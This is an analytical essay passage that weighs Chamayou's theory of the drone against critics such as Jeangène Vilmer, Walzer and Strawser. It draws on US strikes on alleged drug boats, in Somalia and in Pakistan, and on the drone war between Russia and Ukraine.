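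Since September 2025 American forces have also been attacking boats that the government accuses of carrying drugs. Turse (2026), in *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes*, gives the toll of the first year. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, report that by 1 December 2026 the attacks had also destroyed at least 81 vessels. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) repeats a lower toll from the Associated Press, at least 246, and describes the strike of 30 November, the 73rd the military had disclosed. US Southern Command called the six dead "narco-terrorists". It cited confirmed intelligence and an established smuggling route, but did not give their names or nationalities, or say exactly where they died.

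The word "narco-terrorist" contains a small theory of the prey, since it joins a crime for which police ordinarily arrest people to a label that is supposed to justify killing them. Attacking boats along a known route resembles a deer hunter's wait beside a path, and people in a speedboat can do little to the force that attacks them. Crawford had already listed drug control among the future uses of manhunting. But the boat attacks lack the elusive fugitive. A navy can stop a boat and arrest its crew, so the government cannot argue that its quarry would otherwise get away. None of these features requires a drone, since a crewed aircraft could sink the same boat.

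### The weapon or the policy

The boat strikes therefore lend some support to the objection that Jeangène Vilmer considers most fundamental, that Chamayou wrongly blames the aircraft for an American policy of targeted killing. Jeangène Vilmer compares Chamayou's title to calling a book about Russian cyber attacks "A Theory of the Computer". A government can pursue the same policy with bombers, snipers, commandos or polonium. It can also use drones for other purposes, and most drone missions are surveillance. In Libya, French drones located men firing rockets into inhabited areas, and fighter jets then attacked them. Britain owned armed Reapers without adopting the American policy.

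Chamayou can answer with Simone Weil's rule of studying the means of a war before its ends, to see what consequences using those means necessarily has. *Théorie du drone* applies the rule to weapons, arguing that each kind imposes its own constraints and so helps determine what its owners do with it. On this view, killing that was once exceptional becomes routine because the means are available. Jeangène Vilmer unintentionally supports the argument by quoting Walzer, who would allow drone strikes under tough constraints but fears that, with technology this good, "the criteria for using it are likely to be steadily relaxed".

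The figures mostly support Jeangène Vilmer. Strikes in Pakistan fell by more than half in two years, although the CIA kept its drones. In Somalia, the United States carried out more than twice as many strikes in 2025 as in Biden's four years. DeCamp (2026), in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia*, connects this rise with Trump's decision to lift restrictions on strikes and raids outside declared combat zones. Semafor's *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* describes a similar change in 2017, when the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes and moved their approval away from the White House. New America warns that policy is not the only influence, because an attack on an allied base can also prompt a strike. But a weapon that stays the same cannot by itself explain such large changes. The campaign in Somalia has not relied on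 drones alone, either. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* also lists gunships, attack helicopters, naval bombardment and cruise missiles.

The record refutes Weil's rule if her "necessarily" means that drones compel a state to hunt people, but the rule is more convincing as a claim about what drones make easy. Small Wars Journal's *Somalia’s Endless War* (2026) quotes New America's observation that American counterterrorism in Pakistan and Yemen consisted mostly of drone strikes, whereas in Somalia it also included ground raids. In the first two countries, the United States could keep killing people for years with few soldiers on the ground. Jeangène Vilmer is sure that without drones it would have used missiles and bombers there. Chamayou thinks it might not have intervened at all, because those weapons would have killed so many bystanders that the damage to its reputation would have been too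 great. Neither can prove what would have happened, but Chamayou's argument requires only that some of the strikes would not have been worth carrying out by other means, which is probably true. If so, drones partly account for the number of people killed, though the government remains responsible for the decision to hunt them.

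## Was war ever a duel, and does equal risk matter?

Drones may make it easier to hunt people, but this is troubling only if hunting an enemy is worse than fighting him. Chamayou thinks it is, because a hunt lacks the structure of a duel. His critics answer that wars rarely had that structure, and that nobody owes an enemy an equal chance to kill.

The image of war as a duel comes from Clausewitz, who calls war "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale" in *On War*. He compares it to two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other and so make him incapable of further resistance, and concludes that war is an act of force to compel an opponent to do our will. The wrestlers need not be equally strong or run equal risks, and wrestlers seldom risk their lives. But Clausewitz does require resistance, because he holds that war is always a collision of two living forces and that there would be no war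 if one side were completely passive.

By this standard a single drone strike is not a duel, since a man asleep in a house in Waziristan does nothing to the people who kill him. The same is true of a sniper's shot. But Clausewitz was defining wars, not the incidents in them. The Taliban and al-Qaeda had aims of their own and pursued them by force, so the war had two opposing wills. They sometimes even reached the people hunting them, as in December 2009, when a suicide bomber killed seven Americans at a CIA base near Khost, Afghanistan, that helped find targets for drones in Pakistan. Chamayou is right that the strike lacks the structure of a duel, but it does not follow that the war lacks it too.

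### Javelins, missiles and drones

Jeangène Vilmer argues that humans have always used their ingenuity to kill from safety, first with javelins, catapults and bows, and later with artillery, submarines and missiles. On this view, the drone is only the latest product of the human wish to stay alive. The historian David Bell makes a similar argument and, according to *Theory of the drone 7* on the blog Geographical Imaginations, remarks that no critic of drones seems to miss the pike. Gregory, who is generally sympathetic to Chamayou, concedes in *Ideology of the drone*, on the same blog, that the history of modern war is one of killing from ever greater distances.

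In *Théorie du drone*, Chamayou too concedes that the drone grew out of an old desire, present throughout the history of ballistic weapons, to reach the enemy before the enemy can reach you. He quotes David Deptula, an Air Force officer, who saw the real advantage of such aircraft as projecting power without projecting vulnerability. Chamayou considers only the last step new, from a small risk for the attacker to none.

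It is doubtful that so much depends on the step from little risk to none. NATO's crewed bombers over Kosovo had already raised most of the moral concerns before armed drones existed. Carnegie Council's *Willing to Kill But Not to Die?* asked whether America, by bombing from 15,000 feet and insisting on almost no casualties, was drifting towards the policy in its title. Those pilots still ran a small risk, since Serbian gunners shot down two aircraft. But the sailors who fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan in 1998 were about as safe as any drone operator in Nevada, so weapons that kill without exposing their users existed before armed drones. Drones added the ability to wait and watch for days before firing, which makes their use more like hunting but has little to do with the operator's safety.

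Chamayou also answers by accepting that killing from safety is old and asking where it was practised. He finds the closest precedent in Europe's colonial wars, in which armies killed masses of people and were "hardly scratched" themselves. Gregory points out that Bell's defence of drones conspicuously omits these wars. Jeangène Vilmer replies that Chamayou picked the colonial period to suit his politics, because the same behaviour is found in every age. He is right that it is universal, but this does little for his case if one-sided killing has often gone with massacre.

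### What the prey has done

Jeangène Vilmer argues that hunting is a misleading picture of targeted killing. A hunter kills an animal for food or amusement, though it has done nothing to him, while a state selects a terrorist for what he has done or may be about to do. His example is Mullah Fazlullah, who established a reign of terror in Pakistan's Swat Valley, ordered the murder of the schoolgirl Malala Yousafzai, who survived, and later led the Pakistani Taliban. Describing such a man as prey that flees or hides invites the sympathy one feels for a frightened deer. Jeangène Vilmer also complains that the book leaves out the attacks that prompted the strikes. He compares it to an account of police breaking down a door at six in the morning that omits why they came.

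Part of this criticism does not apply to Chamayou. The prey in his account is always human, and a guilty man can be hunted just as an innocent one can. Three American officers studied bounty hunters and marshals for that reason in their thesis on manhunting. The complaint about omissions is stronger. Chamayou likens Bush's hunt for men in the caves of Afghanistan to the hunting of Indians that the Spanish theologian Sepúlveda discussed in the sixteenth century. Both groups of hunters may have talked about their enemies in similar ways, but al-Qaeda had attacked the United States, whereas the Indians had not attacked Spain.

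Chamayou's better reply is that a target's guilt can justify killing him only if the attackers know who he is. When American officials praised the precision of drones, he answered that a guillotine's sharp blade does not help to distinguish the guilty from the innocent. Jeangène Vilmer thinks this comparison fails because a drone, unlike a guillotine, also gathers the evidence. Its crew may see a man burying a bomb in a road and attack at once. This is a good answer in that case, but not for signature strikes, which Jeangène Vilmer himself condemns.

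Michael Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, discusses a test even weaker than suspicious behaviour. *The New York Times* had reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants. Walzer compares this with the Athenians, who killed all the men of military age when they captured Melos. The Americans did not set out to kill every such man, but they made each one liable to be killed while knowing only his sex and approximate age. Walzer allows that Obama may have dropped the rule after the newspaper described it.

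How far one can trust the official figures also depends on how officials counted the dead. In 2016 the American government reported that 473 strikes outside conventional war zones had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Independent estimates of civilian deaths in Pakistan alone ranged from 150 to 900. The government said it classed people as combatants based on acts that reliably showed they belonged to an enemy group, but it did not explain what "reliably" meant. Jeangène Vilmer's defence assumes that somebody has established what the target did, but for many of the dead nobody outside the government can check whether anyone did.

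His further argument does not depend on the guilt of each target. He expects that if the strikes stopped, Pakistan's own forces would attack the same groups and kill more civilians. Between late 2008 and late 2010 the Pakistani air force dropped 10,600 bombs on the tribal areas, and the army's 2009 offensive in Swat killed nearly 2,000 people and displaced 3.4 million. Anyone who wants the strikes to end should address this toll. But the Pakistani campaign took place when American strikes were most frequent, so the strikes evidently did not prevent it, and he is guessing that the army would have done even worse without them.

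### Whether the killer must be at risk

Bradley Strawser, unlike Chamayou, thinks the safety of drone operators is a reason to use drones. *Moral Predators* (2010) argues from what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk: someone who orders another person to do something good should not expose him to lethal danger that does not help to get it done. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a soldier can, the commander should send the robot. By the same reasoning, a state that fights for a just cause has a duty to use a drone if it can do the job equally well. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones merely extend "a long historical trajectory" of moving the warrior away from his foe. According to Drone Wars' *reflecting on the recent rash of writing on morality and drones* (2012), Strawser admitted to a "gut feeling" that such lopsided killing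 is odd, but dismissed it by comparing the attackers to police.

Chamayou answers a cruder argument than Strawser's. He quotes a British report which held that using unmanned aircraft is "in itself morally justified" because it saves aircrew, and a magazine's promise that "Nobody dies – except the enemy." He objects that this is a double standard, which nobody could want as a universal rule. Strawser's principle can easily be made universal, because it allows anyone fighting for a just cause to protect his soldiers and forbids anyone fighting for an unjust one to kill at all.

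The Brooklyn Rail (2016) suggests testing the two intuitions by varying the cause being fought for. One-sided killing by drone resembles extermination, but it disturbs us less if the targets really were about to carry out ethnic cleansing or a serious terrorist attack. Keeping soldiers out of danger looks like a duty, though it seems less compelling if their orders serve an unjust end. In both cases our judgement changes while the risk stays the same. This is awkward for Chamayou, who makes the right to kill depend on both sides being at risk.

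Walzer rejects the idea that the justice of a killing depends on whether the killer also risks death. Albert Camus, in his play about Russian revolutionaries, made the justice of an assassination depend on the assassin's willingness to die. Walzer remarks that Camus obviously hadn't heard of suicide bombers. A bomber who dies in a crowded market has accepted the greatest possible risk, but that doesn't make his act any better. Walzer judges a killing by who the target is and whether there was an alternative.

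Walzer therefore accepts targeted killing only under tough conditions, which depend on the place. He thinks American forces could rightly have attacked a van of al-Qaeda militants in Afghanistan in 2002, because it was a war zone, but police in Philadelphia would have had to arrest the same men and give them lawyers. The United States did attack such a van that year in Yemen, which was neither at war nor a place where anyone could make arrests. Walzer argues by analogy for this case and suggests stricter criteria than in a war zone. Kenneth Anderson, whom Law Gazette quotes in discussing Chamayou's book, would go further and create a new body of law for these cases. Chamayou distrusts such hybrids, understandably, since whoever writes the stricter criteria may also relax them.

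Walzer had seemed to take the opposite view during the Kosovo war, when he wrote that those who kill must be prepared to die, a line Chamayou likes to quote. But the two positions are compatible. In 1999 Walzer was objecting to leaders who treated their own soldiers' lives as precious and other people's as expendable. In 2016 he still insisted that agents must accept danger when they need a closer look to be sure whom they are attacking. He recalled that after the bombing of the USS Cole in 2000, the CIA located bin Laden's camp, but its photographs showed children's swings beside the huts, and the United States did not attack. On this account, soldiers owe it to bystanders, not to the enemy, to accept risk.

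This gives Chamayou a better objection than the one he draws from Pufendorf. He criticizes the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin, who proposed in 2005 that a state fighting terrorism should put the safety of its own soldiers above that of civilians outside its control. *Theory of the drone 11*, also on Geographical Imaginations, follows his argument that such a rule demolishes the established distinction between combatants and civilians. Strawser's principle is narrower, since it applies only where the safer means is no worse for anyone else, but that condition is easy to forget. Chamayou notes that a drone's missile kills within 15 to 20 metres and a hand grenade within three, so a commando may spare people whom a missile would kill. Jeangène Vilmer replies that the realistic alternative is a cruise missile, with a radius of about 30 metres. The right comparison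 depends on whether a government would ever send the commando, which becomes less likely the safer its soldiers are at home.

### War, police and the older hunt

Critics on Chamayou's own side of politics doubt that drone warfare broke with an earlier kind of war. In *The Dream of Pacification*, Neocleous (2013) cites the historians Azar Gat and James Whitman for the view that raids were far more common than the pitched battles and sieges that fill most histories of war. Whitman describes most warfare as a hunt in which armed men attacked people who could not defend themselves. Aristotle classed war as a kind of hunting. In the Americas, the Spanish captain Bernardo de Vargas Machuca advised his countrymen to copy the Indians, who fought like hunters, and to rely on ambush and constant movement. If this is right, Chamayou has compared drone warfare with a kind of war that was always the exception.

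Wall (2013), in *Unmanning the Police Manhunt*, applies the point to aircraft. He warns against fetishizing the drone as a radical break, because governments saw air power as a way of policing from early on. In the 1920s imperial powers used aircraft to watch and bomb rebellious colonies. Mine owners' forces bombed striking coal miners at Blair Mountain in West Virginia in 1921, and in 1985 a police helicopter bombed the headquarters of the activist group MOVE. For Wall the police drone belongs to this history. In 2010, police on Merseyside lost a suspected car thief in fog, used a drone that detected his body heat to find him in some bushes, and sent a foot patrol to arrest him. A sheriff in South Carolina said of criminals pursued by his drone that "they can't run". Chamayou had found a similar slogan, "You can run, but you'll only die tired", on a T-shirt celebrating American drones.

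The historical point is persuasive, and Chamayou can accept most of it. He wrote a history of manhunts and says himself that states have practised assassination since ancient times. In his 2011 essay, he identifies the novelty as governments now doing this openly and claiming that it is lawful. Medieval raids do not contradict his claim of novelty. Yet he also describes the combination of war and hunting as a kind of monster, which suggests that the two were once properly separate, and the raids are evidence against that.

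Neocleous loses a useful distinction by removing the break. He regards the distinction between a military and a police model as an obstacle to radical thought, since both powers impose a social order. But the suspect on Merseyside went to a police station, while the men in the van in Yemen died. We need the distinction to explain what is wrong with treating a suspect as an enemy soldier. Neocleous also stretches the hunt to cover the patenting of seeds in occupied Iraq, which he calls part of a "hunt for accumulation". Nobody tracks or catches anyone there, so "hunt" has become the metaphor that Chamayou wanted to avoid.

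### When both sides have drones

Jeangène Vilmer accused Chamayou of writing as if only the United States and its allies would ever have armed drones. In 2014 he counted 87 countries that had drones of some kind, and noted that a Chinese copy of the Reaper sold for about a million dollars, a small fraction of the original's price. Walzer ended Dissent's *Targeted Killing and Drone Warfare* by asking readers to imagine a world "where everybody has drones". In 2016 he thought that most people would find drones less frightening than carpet bombing, and that the fear they left behind would be local and temporary. He also considered a darker prospect, citing Chamayou, in which states' machines hunt down anyone they are programmed to recognise as an enemy, but he set it aside as science fiction.

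Russia and Ukraine have since fought the war that Walzer asked his readers to imagine. Both armies fly reusable quadcopters that drop grenades, and large numbers of small one-way craft that a pilot steers into the target by video. Chamayou wrote about reusable hunter-killers, but the pilots of these one-way craft often do what he describes, picking out a single soldier and following him as he runs or hides. Unlike drone crews in Nevada, they work from cellars and dugouts near the front because their drones have a short range. Enemy drone pilots can hunt them there in turn. The other side looks for them by tracing their radio signals, watching for launches and following supply vehicles. In 2025 Rubicon, a Russian drone organisation, made Ukrainian drone crews one of its main targets.

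Chamayou expected hunted people to turn on their hunters, but he did not describe a war in which each side hunts the other at the same time. Such a war is a duel in Clausewitz's sense, even though much of the killing is done by hunting individuals. Hunting individuals therefore does not require the hunter to be safe, and *Théorie du drone* is mistaken wherever it treats the hunting and the safety as one thing.

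The closest match to Chamayou's hunt is in the province of Kherson, where the victims are civilians. *They are hunting us*, published by the United Nations Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine in May 2025, reported that Russian drone operators across the Dnipro river had been attacking people on foot, on bicycles, in cars and in ambulances since July 2024. The operators could see on camera whom they were attacking. The attacks had killed almost 150 civilians, and the Commission concluded that they amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October, when it had documented attacks in three provinces, the Commission found that they had also driven people from their homes, and it added the crime of forcible transfer. Chamayou distinguished hunts that pursue people from hunts that expel them, but in Kherson the operators expel people by pursuing them. Walzer expected the fear to be temporary,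 which looks badly wrong there.

The people of Kherson cannot hit back, but the Ukrainian army can, and the Russian drone operators across the river are within its range. An operator who follows a woman on a bicycle and drops a grenade on her commits the same crime whether or not he is in danger himself.
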